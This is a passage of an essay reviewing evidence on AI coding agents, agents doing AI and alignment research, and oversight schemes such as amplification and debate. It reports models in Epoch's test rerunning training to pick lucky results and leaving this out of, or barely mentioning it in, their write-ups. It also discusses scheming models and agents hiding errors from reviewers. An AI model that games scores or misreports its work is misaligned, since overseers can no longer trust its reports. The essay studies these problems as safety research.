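Architecture matters over months, longer than the hours a benchmark lasts. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) follows 806 open-source projects on GitHub that contained configuration files for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The study treats the date of the first such file as the start of adoption, which in most cases fell between August 2024 and March 2025. It matches these projects with 1,380 others that had not visibly adopted Cursor but were similar in recent activity, age and programming language.

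The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. The researchers compared how much each project changed after adoption with the change they would have expected from its own past and from similar projects over the same months. This removes trends that affected all the projects, as long as the adopting projects and the similar ones would otherwise have developed in parallel.

| Outcome after adoption | Average change |
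|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | no significant effect |
| Lines of code added per month | +28.6% |
| Automatic warnings about possible faults | +30.3% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |

Projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected in the first month. After two months this gain in speed had disappeared, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

The 41.6% refers to the complexity of the whole codebase, which increases with its size. When He and colleagues adjusted for size and pace of work, the effect of Cursor on complexity was about 9%, which suggests that most of the extra complexity came from writing more code. The same adjustment eliminated the effect on warnings.

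He and colleagues also found that greater complexity led to slower work later. Complexity can't explain the whole slowdown, though, because they estimate it would have to rise by about 300% to cancel the gain from Cursor. They think many developers tried the tool, grew frustrated and used it less. Projects that were still editing their Cursor settings kept some of the extra speed. The researchers also doubt whether complexity measures designed for human-written code assess AI-written code fairly.

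This is the best evidence here about ordinary projects, and it shows a modest negative effect. It covers tools from 2024 and early 2025, which are much weaker than today's.

### Better models and separate restructuring

One reply is that newer models will produce better architecture without any special effort. So far, the SlopCodeBench scores from Snorkel AI give this little support:

| Model and effort setting | Strict pass rate | Erosion |
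|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 |

The table on that page doesn't yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Among the models it does include, erosion has not fallen steadily from one generation to the next, and the best strict pass rate has risen by less than two points since GPT-5.5. More effort lowered erosion considerably for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but Opus 5.5's pass rate also fell. Newer models have clearly improved at avoiding duplicated or needlessly wordy lines. The share of such lines fell from 32% for GPT-5.5 to 16% for GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting, slightly below the average of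 19% for the human projects.

A more promising reply is to have some agents restructure code that others have written. He et al. suggest that teams do this whenever quality measures pass a threshold. Restructuring has an advantage over other design work because it should leave the program's behaviour unchanged, which existing tests can check automatically. The tests can't check whether the new structure is better, but a failed attempt does little harm if they are good.

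The experiments above don't properly test this reply. The planning prompt in SlopCodeBench ended with an instruction to restructure the code, and it lowered GPT-5.5's erosion to 0.29. But the same agent had to add the feature and restructure the code in one session, and its strict pass rate fell to 8.2%. The prompt against bad habits told agents at later checkpoints to focus only on the new features, which if anything discouraged restructuring. An agent that only had to restructure the code, and had a list of the changes the team expects, might do much better. Somebody who knows the team's plans would have to supply that list.

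### If rewriting becomes cheap

The most radical reply is that architecture will stop mattering much. Engineers care about architecture because changing a badly designed program used to take months. If an AI can rewrite the whole program in an afternoon, the team can discard the old one. In Snorkel AI's *SlopCodeBench* (2026), an interview about the benchmark, Orlanski says rewriting eroded code can already be less work than deciphering it.

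The reply is convincing for small programs. GPT-5.5 attempted all 36 SlopCodeBench problems, including every checkpoint, for $296, or about $8 per problem. At that price, it wouldn't be worth spending an engineer's day improving the structure of one of these programs.

For larger systems, the reply puts a limit on the loss, since a team never has to put up with a poor architecture that costs more than replacing it:

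loss from a poor architecture ≤ cost of writing the code again + cost of checking it again + cost of moving users and data to the new version

AI has sharply reduced the work of rewriting software. How much work it takes to re-establish trust depends on where people's trust in the old version came from. The rewritten zlib library has a three-line theorem that guarantees users get their data back, and an agent could restructure the code as often as it liked and have Lean check a new proof each time. A program with a detailed specification and thorough tests, such as the C compiler that AI agents have built, comes fairly close to this. But if trust came from expert review or years of use, a rewrite loses much of it. An airline would not accept new flight-control software just because it was easy to write, and the people who must assess it are as scarce as before.

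Tests also tend to omit behaviour that nobody thought to specify. An old program may contain a strange-looking rule that one important customer relies on, and an agent that rewrites the program from its specification will drop that rule. Reading the old code carefully would reveal the rule, but then the team has to decipher the code it hoped to throw away, which perhaps no person understands any more.

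The third cost falls the least. The online shop can replace its charger overnight, but the new charger still has to recognize the idempotency keys that the old one accepted, or a retry that arrives during the switch will charge a customer twice. If the sender belongs to another company, the shop can't change the key format without that company's agreement. Easier rewriting therefore helps most with choices that stay inside one program. Choices that many programs and organizations share, such as a data format or a payment protocol, still need the care Parnas recommended.

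## Choosing directions and weighing results in research

A team that dislikes how a piece of software is designed can have an AI rewrite it, because people usually agree on what the software is for. In research, working out what to look for is a large part of the job. A reviewer can approve every experiment in a research programme without considering any of the decisions that set its direction, such as which question to pursue.

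Suppose a company wants to know whether its new language model deceives users. Its researchers run a hundred experiments in which the model answers trivia questions, and the code, statistics and reported numbers are all correct. The research can still fail to answer the company's question. The model may be truthful about trivia but hide its mistakes during long tasks, in which case the team tested the wrong thing. Or the team may measure honesty by how often the model admits uncertainty, then train it to score well until it answers every question with "I'm not sure". Or the team may use only short conversations in English and conclude in its final report that the model is honest everywhere. Someone who checks the experiments one by one won't find this last mistake, because each experiment supports a narrow claim and the team generalizes too far only in the report.

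AI agents already run many experiments at AI companies. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the November 2026 *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute. A few studies have tested what happens when agents make those decisions themselves.

### Agents with an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on those questions. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and full access to the web. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect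 changes in the character of the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with hypotheses that the graders found reasonable and close to their own early ideas. On the question about tables, the agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificially altered data. It had more than a hundred hours left, but instead of starting again, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this inference "a huge leap". Even if all six tests were sound, they don't show that a seventh approach would fail. The other agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods,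 but settled on one after five hours because a quick test had given some positive results. So the agents were better at proposing directions than at judging how much evidence they needed before keeping or dropping one.

AI reviewers noticed much of what was wrong. In the final review of the paper on tables, an AI reviewer objected that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish a general negative, and Nguyen made the same point. The agents' own reviewer didn't recommend acceptance in any round of revision. Both agents narrowed their claims and added caveats in response, but neither went back to look for a better approach.

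This is some evidence against premise 4, at least for ordinary research papers, because a review that took little effort detected a bad direction. But both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that nobody should trust this tool on its own.

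Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers also acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A software bug forced the agents to restart their sessions, 14 times in one run and five in the other. Still, when the researchers repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent failed in much the same way.

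Newer models may do better, though the available evidence is indirect. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, including planning research projects. The leading models averaged 65%. A later test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that neither model met Epoch's standard for employees. Both results cover several kinds of work, so they reveal little about research planning in particular.

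### Agents with a number to raise

Agents do much better when somebody else has chosen the goal and a program can measure progress towards it. In one contest, entrants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting method takes 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600. Prime Intellect, an AI company that compared many models on the task, reports that Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closes 82% of the gap. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

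*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to devise a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time. Their methods were compared with SDPO, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it slowed training considerably, and when the researchers adjusted for this and excluded gains that broke the terms of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

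Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from the luckiest ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. If a method has no effect and chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the true average by about 1.5 points on average. Checking any one run would confirm its score, so a reader has to know about the other nine to find the error. Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing, so Epoch's researchers had to examine the work behind each result.

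Kirgis and colleagues saw nothing like this. Their agents gave up attractive claims when test results contradicted those claims. The difference may come from the tasks, since Epoch's agents had to beat a score and Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to satisfy a reviewer, but the models and software also differed.

Newer models didn't fully solve Epoch's task even though their training data probably included the SDPO paper, which contains the answer. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments, much as the agent with the tables gave up on its six approaches. Epoch has used only one human technique for comparison so far, so the 15% isn't a general measure of how well AI does research.

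Even an honest high score can mislead if the measure is a poor guide to the goal. Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, as a small-scale version of people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The measure was the "performance gap recovered":

(strong model's score under weak supervision − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct answers − weak model's score)

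If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong one scores 80% when it learns from correct answers and 75% when it learns from the weak model, the gap recovered is 15/20 = 0.75. Tokenfeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world*, an unsigned summary of the experiment, reports that human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days and the copies of Claude reached 0.97 in another five days. The experiment used very small models, and the effect disappeared when Anthropic applied the best method to a model it sells. The researchers could use the measure to judge how well a method worked in that setting, but they had to try the method elsewhere to learn whether the result held there.

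AI has still sped up research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimates that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (the range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. People can choose the directions while agents do most of the other work, but faster agents produce more results for people to judge.

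### The overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute imagine a case in which that judgement could matter enormously. A developer uses its current AI, Agent N, to help find out whether the next one, Agent N+1, is safe. Agents and human researchers test training methods, study the new model and write papers. Somebody then combines the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

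Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent isn't scheming. They also set aside the case where researchers fail to make Agent N+1 safe and know it. They worry that the assessment could be convincing but wrong.

Their argument starts from the claim that such a programme exists to produce an accurate and reassuring assessment. That's hard to dispute, because "assessment" covers anything from a formal document to one person's judgement, and anyone who decides to release a model relies on one. Some people hope that AI will instead produce a general theory of how AI systems acquire goals. That would leave less to infer from scattered experiments, but somebody would still have to judge whether the theory applied to the model in question.

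The next claim is that the assessment depends on judgements people can't reliably check. Following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzziness is often harmless. For example, people recognise buses in photographs very well, even though nobody can fully specify the criteria. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when they are "hard to supervise", meaning that human judgement is also systematically flawed.

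Assessing Agent N+1 involves at least two such tasks. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models with deliberate flaws. Someone must then decide how much the results reveal about the powerful AI, and how far the various results depend on one another. Work that looks crisp also involves smaller judgements. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour chooses which behaviours to look for, what situations to construct and how to interpret what the model did.

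Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments on how consistently people judge research. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These decisions were very noisy, but a conference can reduce noise by asking more reviewers. The argument that Bowkis and colleagues make depends on the stronger claim that reviewers tend to be wrong in the same direction.

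Their example from the history of science is the aether, the medium through which physicists once thought light travelled. They say that physicists accepted it without supporting evidence until an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A whole field did share a false assumption for decades, but physicists had a reason for it, since the other waves they knew all needed a medium. The experiment that helped to discredit the aether was also an attempt to detect it. In alignment, nobody can yet measure how flawed expert judgement is, because that would require knowing the right answers.

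If these judgements go wrong, the assessment can fail in two ways. A single paper may be mistaken, for example because its evidence of honesty comes from a test that doesn't detect lies. Or each paper may state its uncertainty correctly, but whoever combines the papers may treat them as independent when they share an assumption, as in the earlier example of ten studies with one method.

Comparing papers in pairs won't always reveal the dependence. Suppose papers A and B are each wrong with probability ½, independently, and paper C is wrong exactly when only one of A and B is wrong. Any two of the three look independent, but knowing whether two of them are wrong always tells you whether the third is. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to manipulate its own training, all the papers that assumed it couldn't fail at once.

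### Five reasons AI's errors may be harder to spot

Human research has the same weaknesses, so Bowkis and colleagues need a reason to expect worse from AI. They give five.

They start with optimisation pressure. When training rewards agents for work that people approve of, the errors that survive are the ones people don't notice. Suppose a body of research would contain 100 errors that reviewers can spot and 100 that they can't, and training removes 90 of the first group and none of the second. Hidden errors rise from half of all errors to 100 out of 110, or 91%, but their number hasn't changed and the research as a whole has improved. Training makes things worse only if it also teaches agents to swap visible errors for hidden ones, or if reviewers relax because they find so few. The write-ups in Epoch's test, which obscured the reruns, may be an early sign of agents hiding errors, though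 nobody has shown that training on human approval caused it.

Agents may also make alien mistakes, which reviewers don't look for because people seldom make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model being evaluated that it is facing a test. A reviewer who has seen this once can easily look for it again, but the next generation of agents may make different mistakes.

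The paper's claim that AI research will have more shared errors than human research has partial support. Hossain and colleagues found that models err together much more often than independent judges would. But human researchers also share teachers, methods and fashions, and the study didn't compare models with a panel of people, so it doesn't show that models share more errors than people do.

The fourth reason is volume. Agents can produce far more papers than people can read carefully, and more papers give errors more ways to overlap. It seems likely that people will know some of the work is bad and, to some extent, trust all of it less. If they discounted it correctly, the main result would be wasted effort rather than a catastrophe, with a million AI-written papers counting for perhaps as much as a few thousand human ones. But it's hard to get the discount right, and trusting each paper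 a little less doesn't correct for an assumption that they all share. In the earlier example, each favourable study was three times as probable if the system was safe. A cautious reader who counted each one as only twice as probable would still multiply ten of them into odds of 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, when the right figure was about 10 to 1.

Finally, the solution for a very advanced AI might rest on arguments that people can't follow. People may still be able to trust these arguments if every step is precise. Mathematicians can trust the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for this reason, though nobody has read all 13 million lines. An argument that is both imprecise and beyond human understanding is a problem, and such arguments are more likely in the later stages of the plan than now.

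### Whether later results correct the course

Scientists often make mistakes, but science still progresses because later results expose earlier errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but think it works less well in fields such as psychology. They argue that in alignment the correction may come too late, because a developer with an overoptimistic assessment could release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake.

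The argument depends heavily on this point, because it turns an ordinary research error into a disaster. It applies most clearly to the final decision to release a powerful model. Before that, researchers can test their methods on weaker models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch because they take obviously deceptive actions or write down their intentions. Anthropic's trial of the supervision method on a commercial model was a correction of this sort, and it did no harm. Researchers can't learn from such tests whether a method that works on weak models will also work on a model more capable than the researchers themselves.

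People who are more hopeful about automated alignment research think weaker models can take them a long way. Leike proposed in 2022 that people needn't work out how to align a superintelligent AI by themselves. They could aim for a "minimum viable product", an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and then have it help with the rest. He argued in part that judging alignment research should be much easier than producing it. Kirgis and colleagues' experience fits that hope, since both human graders and AI reviewers could see what was wrong with papers that the agents couldn't fix. But Bowkis and colleagues, citing a 2025 piece by Leike, report minimal progress on training agents for tasks that are hard to supervise.

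In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) develops the hopeful case by sorting research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a score improved. In normal science, they judge whether an experiment was informative and whether a hypothesis fits the data. These judgments are fuzzier, but experiments and mathematics keep correcting them. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they often go on disagreeing.

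Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science. Researchers can inspect a model's internal workings, change its training and repeat experiments at computer speed, so they have much better access to a model than neuroscientists have to a brain. This gives people a reasonable chance of automating this empirical work safely. They could then use it to test ways of evaluating conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well, can reproduce them with the AI's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find the ones they had missed.

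Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments, using finished research that an AI hasn't seen. Epoch's test and the one by Kirgis and colleagues come close to this design, but they measured whether agents could produce good research, not whether people with AI help could recognise it.

Carlsmith also points out that people judge work partly by its source. A string theory textbook deserves some trust if its authors have a good record, even from a reader who can't follow the equations. Researchers could build such a record for an AI by training it on easy problems and checking whether it also does well on harder ones that they can still grade. If it does, that is some evidence that it will do well on problems too hard for them to grade. This kind of trust doesn't come from checking the parts of the work. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this approach could help, but warn that success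 on an easier task is informative only if it predicts success on the real one. For example, an agent that learns to forecast the results of existing honesty tests may not be able to design a test that detects dishonesty.

The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual because it requires combining different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, the task that most worries Bowkis and colleagues. They differ over how much new conceptual work this takes. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that an AI that matches top human researchers won't require major advances that nobody can test, and that people could do most of the remaining conceptual work themselves. Carlsmith expects such advances to matter for a superintelligent AI.

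A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that research into making AI more capable is easier than alignment research, because its results eventually show up in something measurable, such as revenue, and a company whose attempt fails can try again. Alignment research depends on human judgement that may be faulty, and a failure may be permanent. If so, AI might speed up capabilities research well before people can trust it with alignment research.

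### Condensing a body of research

People who can't judge thousands of papers together might be able to judge a few. A developer could have an agent pick out the most important ones, but then everyone would have to trust the agent's selection. Bowkis and colleagues propose a more ambitious method called compactification. An agent would periodically carry out a few new studies designed to capture the findings of the larger body of research. A separate agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would produce a higher score, which developers could train agents to raise.

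Suppose a thousand papers report on how a model behaves in different situations, and five new studies let a reader predict the conclusions of 950 of them. Human experts could then examine the five studies closely, repeat them and argue about their assumptions. The 95% success rate would also give some assurance that the five studies hadn't left out much that was important.

But the score measures agreement with the original papers, not whether they are right. If all thousand rely on a lie detector that doesn't work, the five new studies could rely on it too and still earn a perfect score. They would probably score worse if they exposed the fault, because the reader would then predict different conclusions from those in the papers. The advantage is that the bad assumption would now be in five studies that people read carefully. It is still an open question whether human judgement would catch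 it, though on a smaller scale, and an agent trained to produce persuasive summaries might make it harder to catch.

Another way to reduce the problem is to replace part of the judgement with a count. Engineers who test self-driving cars can list the situations that matter, such as rain, darkness or a child near the road, and measure how many of them the tests covered. Safety researchers could do the same for an AI's behaviour, and add to the list whenever they find a situation they missed. The count would replace some arguments about whether the evidence is broad enough, but it wouldn't show whether the model behaves differently when it can detect that it's being tested. *Automation collapse* suggests looking for more constrained arrangements, in which people define more of the research's structure and can analyse it more easily, but doesn't claim that one will always exist.

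These ideas are still proposals, but researchers could test compactification with current AI. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses AI to help find them. If half of the searchers received the full collection and the other half received only a condensed version, the organisers would learn whether condensing the research makes a shared mistake easier or harder to find.

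## Factored cognition, or dividing a judgement into small ones

Condensing a thousand papers into five still leaves people with five papers to judge. Factored cognition aims to reduce what they must judge to a single narrow claim. Judging whether a codebase is well designed, or whether a body of research shows that a model is safe, is a task, and people can divide tasks. If they can divide this one until every piece is easy to check, premise 4 is false, because the divided judgement is a check on the whole of the kind premise 4 rules out.

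Dividing a judgement differs from checking the parts of a work because the smaller questions come from a question about the whole, so they can cover how the parts interact. An engineer who divides the question "Can this shop charge a customer twice for one purchase?" may well ask what happens when a confirmation gets lost between the online shop's two modules. Testing each module separately would give the engineer no reason to ask this.

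### Amplification and HCH

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to train AI on judgements of this kind. One of their examples compares two designs for a city's public transport. Nobody can tell at a glance which is better, and waiting for the results would take about ten years. But a person can ask which design would be more useful, which would cost more, and what might go wrong with each. The question about cost divides into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the question about construction divides into finding similar projects and working out how this one differs. The person then weighs the answers, which takes value judgements as well as facts.

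Their method, iterated amplification, repeats four steps:

1. A person receives a question and puts subquestions to copies of an AI model.
2. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer to the original question.
3. Developers train the model to give that answer directly, without the subquestions.
4. The improved model answers the subquestions in the next round.

At first the model's answers are useless, so it can learn to answer only questions the person could have answered alone. Its simple answers then help the person with slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer too. The method assumes that a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small, since each round builds on the last.

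In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Beth Barnes describes a model that first imitates a person working alone, then a person with helpers, then a person whose helpers have helpers. Christiano calls the limit of this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an imaginary arrangement in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. If everyone asks ten subquestions, a tree with six levels below the top contains 1,111,111 people, each of whom handles at most one question and ten answers.

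Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle with exact answers. In one, a rule moves each of up to 64 items to a new position, and the question is where an item ends up after many moves. To find its position after 40 moves, the questioner asks for its position after 20, then asks where an item in that position would be after 20 more. The model needed about 7,000 examples of how to divide such questions, whereas ordinary training on these puzzles took tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program did the dividing, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real problems.

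When a judgement concerns a whole, the choice of subquestions is a weak point because an important one may be left out. Boeing divided its safety assessment of the 737 MAX into parts, but none covered how pilots would cope with the warnings and the stabilizer movement together. A million helpers would also miss such a question if none of them thought to ask it. In debate, an opponent has the job of finding the missing question and wins by doing so.

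### One path through a large argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI agents to win debates judged by a human. Both agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which agent gave more true, useful information.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins, and the judge never hears the other arguments about either place. All the possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, but the debate follows only one path through it, because each agent has to choose the one reply it thinks will be decisive.

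One path can be enough because, if the claims fit together properly, a false claim must rest on at least one other false claim. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. In a small version of their example, Alice says there are seven primes below 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules make her split the count in half each time Bob challenges it.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's split | Bob challenges |
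|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge divides 15 by 3, which shows that it isn't prime, and Alice loses. She could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but at every split her counts for the two halves must add up to a false total, so at least one of them is false. The judge only has to add small numbers and test one number at the end. Checking a count of the primes among the first 2^100 numbers (about 10^30) would take 100 splits.

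*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same narrowing might work for a large change to a codebase. One AI writes the change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the first AI defends the value by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version. A person can look up the version quickly without reading the rest of the change. The dispute ends where the new code meets its surroundings, which is where Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs in verified systems.

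### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues also worked out how much a debate could settle in principle if a simple computer program replaced the human judge. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length, such as the square. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of "fast".

Without any debaters, such a judge can answer only easy questions. If Alice can propose a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a timetable exists that avoids every clash. If Bob can reply, the judge can settle whether there is a proposal to which no objection succeeds. Each further round adds another layer of proposal or objection. If the number of rounds can grow as a power of the question's length, debate reaches the class PSPACE, which contains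 every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes finding perfect moves in Go, if the length of the game is limited.

The proof is short because a standard theorem does most of the work. It allows anyone to rewrite a yes-or-no question in PSPACE in this form:

There is a move x₁ such that, for every reply x₂, there is a move x₃ such that … the judge's test gives "yes".

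The number of moves is polynomial, and the test is fast. Alice chooses the moves that follow "there is", and Bob chooses the replies. If the statement is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can always win. When both play perfectly, the judge can therefore learn the answer from who wins, even though the judge could never have worked through all the possible games. Similarly, a beginner can learn which of two Go masters won by counting the final score, without understanding their moves.

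The result is impressive, but it depends on three assumptions that are hard to meet outside mathematics.

The question must be precise enough for the judge's test to settle it. "How many primes are there below 16?" is precise enough, but "Is this research programme worth pursuing?" isn't until somebody decides what would count as a yes and how the answers to smaller questions add up to it. Even well-defined questions cause trouble if they involve chance. Suppose the debaters simulate a process in which every step includes a coin toss, and Alice reports a hundred heads in a row. The whole sequence has a probability of about 1 in 10^30, but no single toss looks wrong, so a debate that narrows down to one toss exposes nothing. Irving and colleagues had no general solution to this problem, which is a case of premise 3 within a method meant to overcome premise 4.

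The judge must also be right at the end of the path. The theorem assumes that the judge is limited but makes no errors, whereas people tend to reject arguments whose conclusions they already disbelieve. The debaters may also agree on a premise that the judge wrongly thinks is false. Because a debate follows only one path, a mistake in the final judgement can decide the whole question. Several judges could vote, but they might share the same errors.

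Finally, the theorem assumes that the agents play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. It shows that the honest side has a winning strategy, but not that training will find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that any theory of such oversight should put learning at its centre. Irving and colleagues treat their theorem as an analogy. Their hopes for real debates depend on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say people must test. Limited computing power turned out to threaten that claim directly.

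### A mistake that nobody can find

Debate can work with ordinary debaters if Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to a wrong step, and the judge checks it. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an honest debater then needs only slightly more computation than it takes to work through the argument once.

But the written argument may be far too long. If an AI reaches its answer in 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full explanation has a million steps. In a debate, Alice could list only her own 1,000 steps and then explain the one Bob chooses. She would write out 2,000 steps instead of a million, and the saving grows with each further level, but Bob has to know which step to choose.

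In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how this can fail, after running debates between people on physics problems. A debater can give an argument that both sides know is wrong, but neither can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number.

A fast test shows that the number RSA-2048 isn't prime, but as far as anyone knows, finding its factors would take an impossible amount of computing. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob has run the fast test, so he knows that at least one of her statements is false, but he can't tell which without information about the factors that nobody has. If he guesses, Alice divides the chosen range in two again, which she can do without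 knowing where the factor is. Bob would have to guess right about a thousand times in a row to find a factor.

The judge can't simply distrust arguments in which nobody can point to an error, because an honest argument can also be long, with every step necessary, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it contains a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, one debater says it is sound, the other says it is flawed, and almost any step the judge examines is correct. Barnes and Christiano accept that the judge could probably tell the difference in the RSA example, because the honest proof is so much simpler. But they found no way to tell in their physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying.

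A layperson can't always check an honest expert's real reasons. A physicist, for example, may be right to feel 90% sure of an answer because of experience with hundreds of similar problems. To convince the layperson, the physicist has to build a different argument from simpler steps, and may find it harder to spot mistakes in that argument.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can establish trust in an argument if a random search would expose its flaws. Suppose a judge can examine 100 of an argument's 1,000 steps. If one wrong step ruins the argument, the judge has a 10% chance of finding it. If ruining the argument takes at least 200 wrong steps, the judge will almost certainly find one. Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither short enough nor robust enough for this check to work. Amplification has the same problem, since a million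 helpers can each give a reasonable answer and one undetected mistake can still make the final answer wrong.

### Making the other side find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate moves the task of finding the error from Bob, the estimator, to Alice, the prover. Alice still divides the claim into subclaims, but Bob now estimates the probability that each is true instead of picking one to attack. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a person judges the last subclaim.

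Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims. All ten would have to be true, but one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false. Alice picks a subclaim and calls his estimate too low. If the subclaim is true, she gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and if it is false, she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

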